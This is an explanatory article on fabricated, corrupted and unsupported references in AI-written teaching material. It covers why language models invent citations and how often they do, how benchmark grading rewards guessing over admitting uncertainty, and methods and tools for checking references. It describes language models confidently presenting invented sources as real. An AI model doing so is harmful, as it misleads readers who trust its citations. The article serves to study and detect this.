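# Fabricated references in AI-written technical training material and their spread into training data

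## What a fabricated reference is and why language models write them

A fabricated reference is a citation of a paper, book, web page or software package that does not exist. Language models write them when a text calls for sources and they supply those sources from memory. People fabricated references before language models did, for other reasons. Fabricated references appear not only in research papers but also in technical training material, which includes textbooks, courses, tutorials, documentation, and the instruction files that teach a skill to an AI agent.

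Here is an invented tutorial paragraph with four citations in it. No real tutorial contains it.

> A program can search a set of documents by turning each one into a ...

The citation of Salton, Wong and Yang is sound. The article exists, the details are right, and it does describe the method.

Okonjo and Reyle is a **fabricated reference**. Nobody wrote the article, and there is no such journal.

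A **corrupted reference** is a citation of a real work with wrong details. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and journal for a paper by Lewis and colleagues when Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked it for papers on its subject. Lewis's paper came out in 2020, in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*.

Brown and colleagues is an **unsupported citation**. The paper is real and the details are correct, but it contains no such claim.

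Fabricated references can also name software packages. Suppose the tutorial also included the command `pip install arrowsearch-lessons`, which tells Python's package installer to fetch a package by that name. If nobody has published the package, the command is a fabricated reference, and a reader is more likely to type it in than to look up a footnote.

### Where the definitions blur

An **unmatched reference** is one that a checker cannot find in its databases, whether or not the work exists. It is easily mistaken for a fabricated one. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, lists harmless reasons for a failed search, including incomplete details and unusual publications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, examined 904 references that seemed to cite a venue in that field. A title search in the Semantic Scholar index returned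 nothing for 239 of them. The study counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the reference contained verifiably false details. A missing author or venue was not enough. *The 17% Gap* (2026), a study of AI survey papers, starts from a similar "presumption of existence" and calls a citation a phantom only after several attempts to recover the intended work have failed.

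Corrupted references are harder to separate from fabricated ones, and researchers draw the line in different places. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes a nonexistent paper from a real paper with corrupted details, as the definitions above do. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, accepts a year that differs only because a preprint preceded the final version, but it treats errors in two or more fields as the most severe form of fabrication. A real paper cited with the wrong venue and the wrong DOI (the permanent identifier publishers register for a work) can count as fabricated under that rule, but it is corrupted under the definitions used here. The two approaches can therefore give quite different counts of fabricated references for the same bibliography.

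A citation can have several wrong fields without being a total fabrication. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Ansari examined 100 hallucinated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. All 100 had several wrong fields, but only 66 were total fabrications.

One of GPT-4.1's answers in Niimi's experiment was a borderline case between a fabricated reference and a distorted one. The model credited Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023. No such article exists, so a reader who searched for the title might well call the reference fabricated. But the same first author did publish "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020, and Niimi scored the answer as a distorted version of it. In practice, a reference is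 distorted rather than fabricated if a checker can identify one particular work that it must refer to, which sometimes takes judgement.

Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that a retracted paper, or one written entirely by a model, still exists. A reference to such a paper is not fabricated, though citing it may be a bad idea.

### From web pages to a language model

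Language models learn partly from web crawls, which are automated collections of public web pages. Common Crawl is the largest open one. Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. They first run it through a curation pipeline, which extracts the text from each page, filters out unwanted pages and removes duplicates. The filters often include a quality classifier, a model that scores pages for traits such as educational value. The prepared text is called a corpus, and developers usually add other sources to it. Niimi notes that Meta's LLaMA models learned from Common Crawl together with papers from the preprint server arXiv and posts from the question site StackExchange. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one) from the text before it. The result is a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to answer questions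 and follow instructions.

### Writing a citation from memory

Suppose a model is drafting a lesson and has just written "as shown by". It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without consulting a catalogue at any step. A surname is likely here, especially one that occurs near this topic in the training data, so the model writes one. An "and" or a year in brackets is likely to follow. The model then adds a title made of words common in the field's titles, a journal that publishes such titles, a volume number and page numbers.

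Language models learn the format of a reference easily because reference lists repeat it so often, but the pairing of a title with its authors is close to arbitrary. The correct continuation becomes by far the most likely one if the training corpus contains that pairing thousands of times. When the pairing appears once or never, many continuations are about equally likely, and nearly all of them are wrong.

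Niimi gives an example of a fabricated reference built partly from real studies. When asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 offered "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the author names, the start of the title and the journal each came from a different real study. The rest of the title and the volume and page numbers were made up.

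Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the argument into mathematics. They begin with an easier task than writing. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half plausible but false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

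where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the real frequencies. For most factual questions there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining tends to make δ small. What remains is that a model which cannot tell true from false statements on some subject will write false ones on it.

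For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, apart from small correction terms. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

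The bound holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true, but it assumes that the facts are random. Bibliographic details are somewhat less random than birthdays, because a title indicates the field and often the decade. The theorem therefore explains why models make more errors about rarely mentioned works, but it doesn't give an error rate for citations. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chat models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave the title of a dissertation that does not exist.

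They also argue, contrary to the common view, that such errors are avoidable. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none of them.

### Often-cited works come out better

Niimi tested the link with frequency directly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, to recommend five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics, then looked up all 100 recommendations in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained at least one error, and 17 matched nothing.

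Niimi then used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details occur in the training corpus. Among the papers that exist, the logarithm of the citation count correlated strongly (0.75) with how closely the generated record matched the true one. A fitted curve puts the turning point at about 90 citations. Records became nearly perfect at 1,248 citations.

The figure of 1,248 is only the citation count of the least-cited paper in the nearly perfect cluster, and answers about more-cited papers can still be wrong. The Goodfellow answer was wrong although the real paper had 19,612 citations, and the Lewis answer was wrong although the real paper had 12,218. Niimi attributes errors like the Goodfellow one to interference, in which several famous papers with similar titles and authors blend into one record. Niimi also reports that the more-cited half of the answers scored 1.245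 out of 2 on average and the less-cited half 0.725, but that comparison overstates the support for the hypothesis. A paper that does not exist has no citations, so the fabricated answers presumably fell into the less-cited half automatically. The correlation among real papers is better evidence. Strictly speaking, it concerns corrupted references, and the fabrication of rare works is a natural extension of the same pattern.

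Some details in a reference are more likely to be correct than others. Titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low citation counts onwards. Co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable throughout. The year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that the model estimates a year from the period when the topic was being actively studied. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The four faulty answers that Niimi shows beside the true records are all dated 2023.

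### Errors in separate fields

In a much larger study, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write references from memory on 50 computing topics. They asked for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles, and collected about 12,000 references per model. They checked each reference field by field against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and gave doubtful cases to another model with web search. Two human experts agreed with 93% of the automatic verdicts in a sample of 200.

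Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part of a reference. When asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time, while accuracy for titles ranged from 11% to 40%. Niimi found that models learn first authors early but are weak on co-authors, so they can still get a full author list wrong. Citation style made no measurable difference. A tidy APA entry is no more trustworthy than a loose one, as one would expect if models learn format and fact separately.

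The models in this study have 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The ranking of the fields is more likely to apply to those systems.

Chen and colleagues then looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether a given field was wrong. Probes tested on the same field they were trained on scored 0.81 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those tested on a different field scored 0.46 to 0.59, so a wrong author and a wrong title leave different traces in this model. The traces overlapped more in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

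They then searched about 1.77 million neurons, the individual units of the network, for those whose activity was associated with errors, and kept between 30 and 224 per field. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching those neurons off instead raised title accuracy to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%.

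The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement "across fields", which goes further than the results. Switching off the year neurons lowered year accuracy from 48.5% to 46.5%. Venue accuracy fell in the same way, from 41.2% to 35.1%, and DOI accuracy hardly changed. Each condition covered roughly 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Switching off random neurons made every field worse, which suggests that the chosen ones are special. But the team did not test amplifying random neurons, and amplifying the title neurons also severely reduced author and DOI accuracy, so it may have damaged the model in general. The probes are solid evidence that signs of an error are present inside the model, but the evidence that particular neurons cause the error, though promising, is still limited.

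In all of these experiments, models listed academic papers on request rather than writing lessons. The mechanism should be the same in a tutorial, since the model draws on the same memory, but the rate of fabrication may differ.

### What a fixed number of sources does

Models often answer despite internal signs of an error, instead of admitting that they have no source. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a related signal, which marks whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing under discussion. Kalai and colleagues blame the tendency to answer anyway on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave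 no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

A request for exactly ten sources also encourages fabrication, because it rules out leaving an entry blank. Chen and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B got 5.0% of references entirely right when asked for five at a time and 1.9% when asked for fifteen. Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate, while errors jumped at the third and stayed high. This is probably because the model runs out of works it can recall well but still has to fill the list.

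Allowing a language model to decline affects whether it attempts a citation. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B two versions of a citation task. One demanded exactly three DOIs and forbade hedging. The other allowed up to three, or none with a statement of uncertainty. When allowed to decline, the model returned no DOI and expressed uncertainty in about three quarters of cases. Under the strict wording, it gave three acceptable-looking DOIs only 25% to 35% of the time, and many of the other answers hedged anyway. The test covered one small model with 20 items per condition. The scoring checked the form of the answers but not whether the DOIs led anywhere, so the results don't show how many of the attempted citations were fabricated.

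A chapter template for teaching material might require ten items of further reading, even on an obscure topic where the model may not be able to recall ten works.

### Fabricated references before AI

People have also cited nonexistent papers without help from language models. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, used to show authors how to format a journal reference with a made-up example: Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), "The art of writing a scientific article", volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 publications in the Web of Science database that cited it.

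Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and Harzing eventually found the reason in a conference's submission template, which ended with a sample reference list. Some authors typed their own text over the rest of the template but left the sample list in. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of the papers in Procedia, the Elsevier conference series where the reference appeared most often.

Forgetfulness does not explain every case, though. Harzing checked the most-cited papers that cited the phantom and could open twelve of them. In eight, the phantom supported a specific statement on a subject unrelated to writing articles. Harzing suspected numbered citations, which make a wrong source hard to spot, and perhaps a fault in the typesetting software. The number of citations kept growing. Harzing's follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), put the Web of Science total above 500,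 and a page at Rutgers University (2020) records 1,180 citations in Google Scholar, which covers more publications.

Computing has its own phantom reference, which more closely resembles what language models do. *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* (Dubin, 2004) traces a much-cited 1975 overview, "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", that Salton never published. Researchers had blended two real articles from 1975, one of which is correctly cited in the tutorial paragraph above. The phantom even appears in a few late papers that list Salton as a co-author. Dubin's explanation is that everyone assumed such an overview must exist because the idea was so well known.

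Some references went unmatched long before language models were in wide use. That share is the **baseline rate**, and any count of bad references today has to allow for it. In the older cases, people copied a reference to the same nonexistent work from paper to paper, while a model can produce a new fabricated reference with every request.

### What web search changes

Many current systems search for documents and write from what they find instead of relying on memory alone, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Tay, a librarian, describes a strict version in which the model writes only the identifier of a retrieved document. An ordinary program then checks that the identifier exists and fills in the citation from the database. With a fixed, curated collection, this nearly eliminates fabricated references. It doesn't prevent unsupported citations, because the model can still misstate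 what a real document contains.

Search over the open web is less dependable. The model can still cite works it did not find, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The web also contains fabricated references. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, about a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. It replied that the paper was real and, as proof, linked to the web page of another article that had cited it. A paid version with more reasoning recognised the fake with some prompts but not others. This was an informal test of one reference, but the risk does not depend on which model is used. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a person who looks up the title can find an entry, with a citation count, for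 an article nobody wrote.

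## Checking a single reference

A person can check whether a cited work exists by working through five steps, starting with the quickest, and stopping once they find a work with the right title and authors. Failing to find it is weaker evidence, so it is fair to call the reference fabricated only after several searches have failed in places where the work ought to appear. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such checks almost entirely on research papers, so the figures below are only a rough guide for tutorials and textbooks.

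### The five steps

The first step is to split the reference into its fields: authors, year, title, venue, volume, pages, and any DOI or link. This exposes some fabrications without a lookup. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing checkers, lists placeholder authors and future publication dates among such errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a study of language-processing conferences, shows a published reference to a preprint "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". A well-formed fabrication passes this step. When a program splits the reference, an apparent error may come from the program. The same study found that GROBID, a widely used parser, sometimes recovered only about ten references from a paper with 50. A title that the parser has cut in half will fail every later search, so the original page should be checked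 first.

The next step is to open the DOI or link and compare the title and authors with those in the reference. This comparison matters more than whether the link works. A DOI that leads nowhere may be invented or mistyped. One that leads to a different work is more suspicious, but a real paper can carry a wrong DOI, in which case the reference is corrupted. Kim and colleagues tested a program that checked only whether each DOI resolved, and it caught just 22% of the bad references. It could not detect a real DOI attached to the wrong paper, and even among the valid references in the benchmark, only 46% had a DOI. A dead web link usually means that somebody moved or deleted the page. A saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine would prove that the page existed, but the lack of one proves little.

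The next step is to search for the title in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes their strengths. Crossref has records of over 140 million works with DOIs but may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar indexes over 200 million papers and is strong in computing and biomedicine. OpenAlex combines several sources and has the broadest coverage, but its records are less consistent. A title search finds real works behind references with a wrong year, venue or DOI, and so separates corrupted references from fabricated ones. It misses works outside the three indexes and works whose titles are badly garbled in the reference. Failing to find a work in one database means very little, but failing to find it in any of the three is a real warning, provided that they normally hold that kind of work. An entry found only in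 Google Scholar does not prove that the work exists.

If the title search fails, the next step is to check the journal's or conference's own table of contents. That list is complete, so it can show that a work is absent, which a database cannot. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, found a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" at the 2021 OSDI conference, but no such paper in the complete proceedings. Another reference placed an article in volume 54 of an engineering education journal in 2018, but the volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records for that year. A work missing from the list may still be real, with the wrong venue cited. Its absence therefore shows that the citation is wrong as it stands, and suggests fabrication only together with the failed title search.

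If doubt remains, the checker can write to the named author. This may be the only way to identify an internal report or unpublished draft, and Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the references they couldn't trace were to such documents. A clear denial settles the matter, but the question stays open if the author doesn't reply. Writing won't help if the names are invented, or as common as Alex Brown and James Wilson, the names given for an untraceable article cited in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. It may be easier to ask whoever wrote the citing text for a copy of the source.

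### A worked example

A paper at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, cites this work:

- Title: "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback"
- Authors: Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black
- Venue: *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*
- Year, volume and pages: 2022, volume 10, pages 1 to 15

Nothing in the fields looks wrong. The journal is real, the three names belong to researchers in the field, and the title is plausible.

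Sakai and colleagues report that the title in the reference links to "Canine: Pre-training an Efficient Tokenization-Free Encoder for Language Representation", a 2022 paper by Clark and colleagues. That paper's title, authors and subject all differ from those in the reference, so either the link or the whole reference is wrong. A checker that tested only for dead links would have passed the reference, because the link works.

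Sakai and colleagues matched titles against the ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP (an index of computing publications) and OpenAlex, then searched by hand for the unmatched ones. They found no such paper. The ACL Anthology lists everything this journal has published, so the failed search there also completes the fourth step. Asking one of the three researchers would make the result certain, but the evidence is already strong enough to call the reference fabricated.

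In a second case, a 2021 conference paper cites Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Xu and colleagues found nothing under that title in Google Scholar or DBLP. After a longer search, they found a paper by the same authors at the same venue, called "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a long subtitle. The reference is corrupted because somebody abbreviated the title so much that searches could not match it.

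### Fuzzy title matching

Few references reproduce a title letter for letter, so programs look for titles that are nearly the same. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. Programs convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer title)

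"A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval" is a nonexistent overview attributed to Salton. Turning its title into that of the real article, "A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing", takes 15 edits. The longer title has 46 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 15/46, or 0.67. A checker that requires 0.9 would correctly flag the nonexistent overview.

The same checker would accept some altered titles and reject some references to real papers. If a model changed "NLP" to "QA" in "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks", the altered title would score 0.95 and pass. The reference to Kenny and Keane's real paper would fail because the cited title is so much shorter than the true one that the score cannot exceed 0.28.

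A higher threshold catches more fabrications that resemble a real title, but it also flags more real references whose titles contain typing errors or lack subtitles. Sakai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used 0.9. In Xu and colleagues' study, only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models had generated. The 50.3% is not a detection rate, because many of the generated references were to real works. Xu and colleagues also checked 800 generated references by hand. All 400 that scored above 0.9 were real, and 392 of the 400 that scored 0.9 or less were invalid.

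Even so, most flags in published papers were false alarms, because fabrications are so rare there. Their program extracted 2.2 million references from the 56,381 papers and flagged 2,530 of those references. Sixteen research assistants checked the flags over about a month and found that 51% were real works, 19% were non-academic sources such as websites and code repositories, and 29% were invalid. A flag is more reliable when the same paper has several. When Sakai and colleagues' program flagged a single reference in a paper, a hand check confirmed a fabrication about 5% of the time. Among papers with four or more flags, the figure was 77%.

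One way to handle the uncertainty is to use two thresholds. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels a reference "existing" if its match score is at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it is below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. In a hand check of 100 references, the "existing" label was right 97% of the time and the "fabricated" label 88%. The "unresolved" label was right only 43% of the time, so a person needs to check those references.

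Checking only the title also misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. Abbonato's checker, also called CheckIfExist, therefore lowers its confidence score when the names don't match. If the title matches perfectly but only half the authors do, the basic score falls from 100 to 75, and the checker subtracts more for names that appear in no database. Fabrications that closely resemble a single real paper are still hard to catch. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker, which searches Semantic Scholar, flagged the great majority of confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS 2025, and that the few it missed were of this kind.

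### What the databases lack

Technical teaching relies on many sources that scholarly databases cover poorly or not at all. For these, a failed Crossref search is almost no evidence that the reference is fabricated, and the checker has to look elsewhere.

| Source | Where to look | Harmless reasons for finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Book | A library catalogue or ISBN search | Different edition, translated title, self-publication |
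| Standard | The catalogue of the body that issued it | A newer version has replaced it |
| Manual or documentation | The maker's site, for the version cited; the Wayback Machine | The maker has moved or removed the page |
| Blog post | The link, the author's site, the Wayback Machine | The site has closed and nobody archived it |
| Software package | The package registry, such as PyPI for Python | The owner has renamed or withdrawn it |
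| Non-English work | Its original title, in the original script | The reference gives only an English translation of the title |

Anyone can register an unused package name, so the checker should confirm both that the package is in the registry and that what it does matches the tutorial's description.

A checker designed for research papers will probably raise many more false alarms on teaching material. Suppose a programming course has 100 references, 40 of them to manuals and blog posts. A program that searches only scholarly databases could flag all 40, even if it made no mistakes about the research papers. In the GHOSTCITE audit, 19% of the flags were for non-academic sources, and those flags came from papers at leading research conferences, which presumably cite such sources less often than a course does.

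The benchmarks for testing checkers contain few of these difficult sources. Most of the valid references in *HALLMARK* are to papers from five large machine learning conferences, and 85% of the references in *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lead to arXiv. Checkers that do well on such references will probably do no better, and may do worse, on those in a course or a manual.

### How accurate the checkers are

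A checker's **sensitivity** is the share of fabricated references it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of real ones it passes. Whoever reviews the flags also needs to know what share of them will be correct, which depends on how rare fabrications are.

RefChecker is one of the most thorough free tools. It looks up each reference in several databases and sends unresolved cases to a web search (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026, *Phantom References*). *Phantom References* counts only nonexistent works and substantial author mismatches as hallucinations, and ignores differences in year or venue. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. If the web search finds a more likely source than the database did, the program checks the reference again against that source (Russinovich, *RefChecker* project page).

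In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker and four other tools on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which had problems. The last column below applies each tool's error rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Expected flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
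| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | about 516 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | about 488 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | about 404 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | about 746 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | about 287 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the real ones. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document. The problem references also include wrong DOIs and venues, so the second column does not measure the detection of fabrications alone. Some false alarms came from errors in reading the PDFs. HalRef, for instance, is built for papers in one conference format. HalluCiteChecker caught the fewest problems, but Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed it to run offline on an ordinary laptop in seconds.

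A language model with access to databases can still raise many false alarms. Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five lookups per reference. It caught 99% of the bad references but also flagged 43% of the good ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although real papers are often missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when every source lacks it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check the rest.

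Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage check, in which an ordinary program, bibtex-updater, settled the clear cases and only the uncertain ones went to the model. This also caught 99% of the bad references but flagged just 3.7% of the good ones. In 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, that means about 56 flags, roughly a third of them correct. They developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

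Khajavi and colleagues also separate searching from judging. Their program finds the closest real publication, and a model then scores the match from 0 to 10. If a link leads to a real paper with a different title, as in the worked example, a second model call reviews the case. On 792 physics references, the program scored 98.3 out of 100 for fabricated references and 81.7 for corrupted ones. The score combines the share of bad references caught with the share of flags that were correct. A language model was instructed to produce all the bad references, which may have made them easier to catch than naturally occurring ones.

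The ranking of checkers also depends on whether a corrupted reference counts as a fabrication. Kim and colleagues' two-stage checker ranks above bibtex-updater alone if flagging a corrupted reference counts as a success, but below it if that counts as a false accusation.

### Asking a model whether a reference is real

A quicker method is to paste the reference into a chatbot and ask whether it is valid. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 this way, with web search, on 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that the test references were unusually hard to check. If the valid ones came from those the team's own program had flagged, they were difficult to find.

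The best judge, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, scored 56%. It flagged all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 references were fabricated, it would flag all 20 along with about 862 valid ones, so only about one flag in 44 would be correct. Checking references at random would be almost as efficient, finding about one fabrication in every 50 checked.

Later models do better, but how much better depends heavily on the test. Working from memory alone on the *HALLMARK* references, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad ones and flagged 15% of the good ones. At those rates, it would flag about 170 of the same 1,000 references, and one in nine of those flags would be correct. GPT-5.4 caught 77% of the bad references and flagged 23% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the good references but missed more than half of the bad ones.

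These rates are unstable. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the same good references in May 2026, and that figure had doubled by September. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many models also treat unfamiliar titles as fake, which is a particular problem for papers newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of valid references to older papers and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no such increase, but they may have seen the newer papers in training. A model that relies on familiarity will probably also have trouble with obscure manuals and blog posts.

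The contrast is even sharper in *CiteAudit*, where GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in one test set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in another, which came from actual manuscripts. A good score on a tidy benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on a messy bibliography. CiteAudit's own system searches the web and then scholarly sources before a model compares the fields. It flagged only 149 of the same 2,889 real references and caught 444 of the 467 bad ones.

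Web search helps when the model uses it. Khajavi and colleagues found that it raised Sonnet 4.6's overall score from 68.7 to 81.2 out of 100. But *CiteAudit* reports that models told to search did not reliably do so, and that it was often unclear where their evidence came from. Anyone who uses a chatbot to check a reference should ask for a link to the work and open it, because a verdict of "real" or "fake" is weak evidence on its own.

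### Does the source support the claim?

A reference can pass all five steps and still be an unsupported citation. In AI-written text, unsupported citations may well be more common than fabricated references. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* by Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia. Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which flagged 178. Staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

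They had expected to find many invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles contained any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Encyclopedia articles are closer to teaching material than research papers are, because they explain a subject to non-specialists. However, a single detector picked out these articles, and chatbots have changed since the articles appeared. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months later, still includes unverifiable claims among its central concerns.

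Better search tools still return some faulty references. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and found that almost none were fabricated. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the underlying index and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

To check whether a reference supports a claim, a person isolates the claim, obtains the full text of the cited work, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) automates these steps for people reviewing research papers, with some loss of accuracy at each step.

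Getting the text of the cited work is the first obstacle. One program found a full copy of 57.6% of 992 references (86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine). More than half of the works it could not obtain had no free copy anywhere. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work.

Finding the passage is harder in a long document. The program's top three passages included the right one 98% of the time on a set of claims where it searched only abstracts, and 68% of the time on another set where it searched complete papers. It might do worse on textbooks and software manuals, which are much longer than papers.

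The last stage is the verdict: supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information. In a test on eight manuscripts with 145 pairs of claims and references, the program agreed with a human annotator 71% of the time. Many of the disagreements were mild, with the program answering "partially supported" in 25 cases where the annotator had chosen "supported". Measured accuracy depends heavily on how "partially supported" is counted. On a set of biomedical citations, with the right passages supplied, accuracy was 72% if it counted as support and 32% if it counted as not enough information.

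The label "not supported" means that the source contradicts the claim. When the source contains nothing about the claim, which was the typical fault in the Wikipedia articles, the closest label is "not enough information". The program also gives that label when the result is uncertain, so a person has to read those cases.

Wiki Education uses a simpler method that needs no software. When Pangram flags a participant's text, staff ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. If the participant can, the text may go back into Wikipedia. The same request works for a tutorial, and the person who added the citation can usually answer it fastest.

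## Estimating the rate across many documents

Checking a sample of references can show how common fabricated ones are in a whole collection, such as all the courses on a website, but a fault in the checking can greatly distort the estimate. *The 17% Gap*, the study of AI survey papers mentioned earlier, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys could not be traced. Its author audited the same surveys again in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

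None of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms was fabricated. Among other faults, the program had included stray text that followed DOIs, so valid ones failed, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

The methods below suit tutorials and textbooks as well as research papers, but the published rates in this section all come from research papers.

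### Choosing what to count

An auditor first writes down which sites or publishers, dates, and languages the collection includes, and whether a page that appears in several places counts once or several times.

The next choice is whether to measure the rate per reference or per document. The rate per reference is the share of references that are fabricated, and the rate per document is the share of documents with at least one fabricated reference. Suppose a collection consists of a short course with 10 references and a textbook with 190, and each contains one fabricated reference. The rate per reference is 2 in 200, or 1%, but the rate per document is 100%. A publisher estimating how many books need correcting needs the rate per document, while someone estimating how many fabricated references a corpus contains needs the rate per reference.

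The share of references that are fabricated can differ greatly from the share of documents that contain them. Russinovich and colleagues found that likely hallucinations usually made up less than 1% of references at four computing conferences. But about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two.

The auditor then draws documents at random, and references at random within each document. Sampling only pages that look AI-written gives the rate for those pages, which may be much higher than the rate for the whole collection. If every document contributes ten references, short reference lists have too much influence on the estimate, so each document's result needs to be weighted by the number of references it lists.

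To estimate a rate per document, the auditor has to check every reference in each chosen document. Someone who checks ten references out of forty will miss a single fabricated one three times out of four. The rate also depends on whether the total includes documents with no references, since many tutorials have none.

### Correcting for checker error

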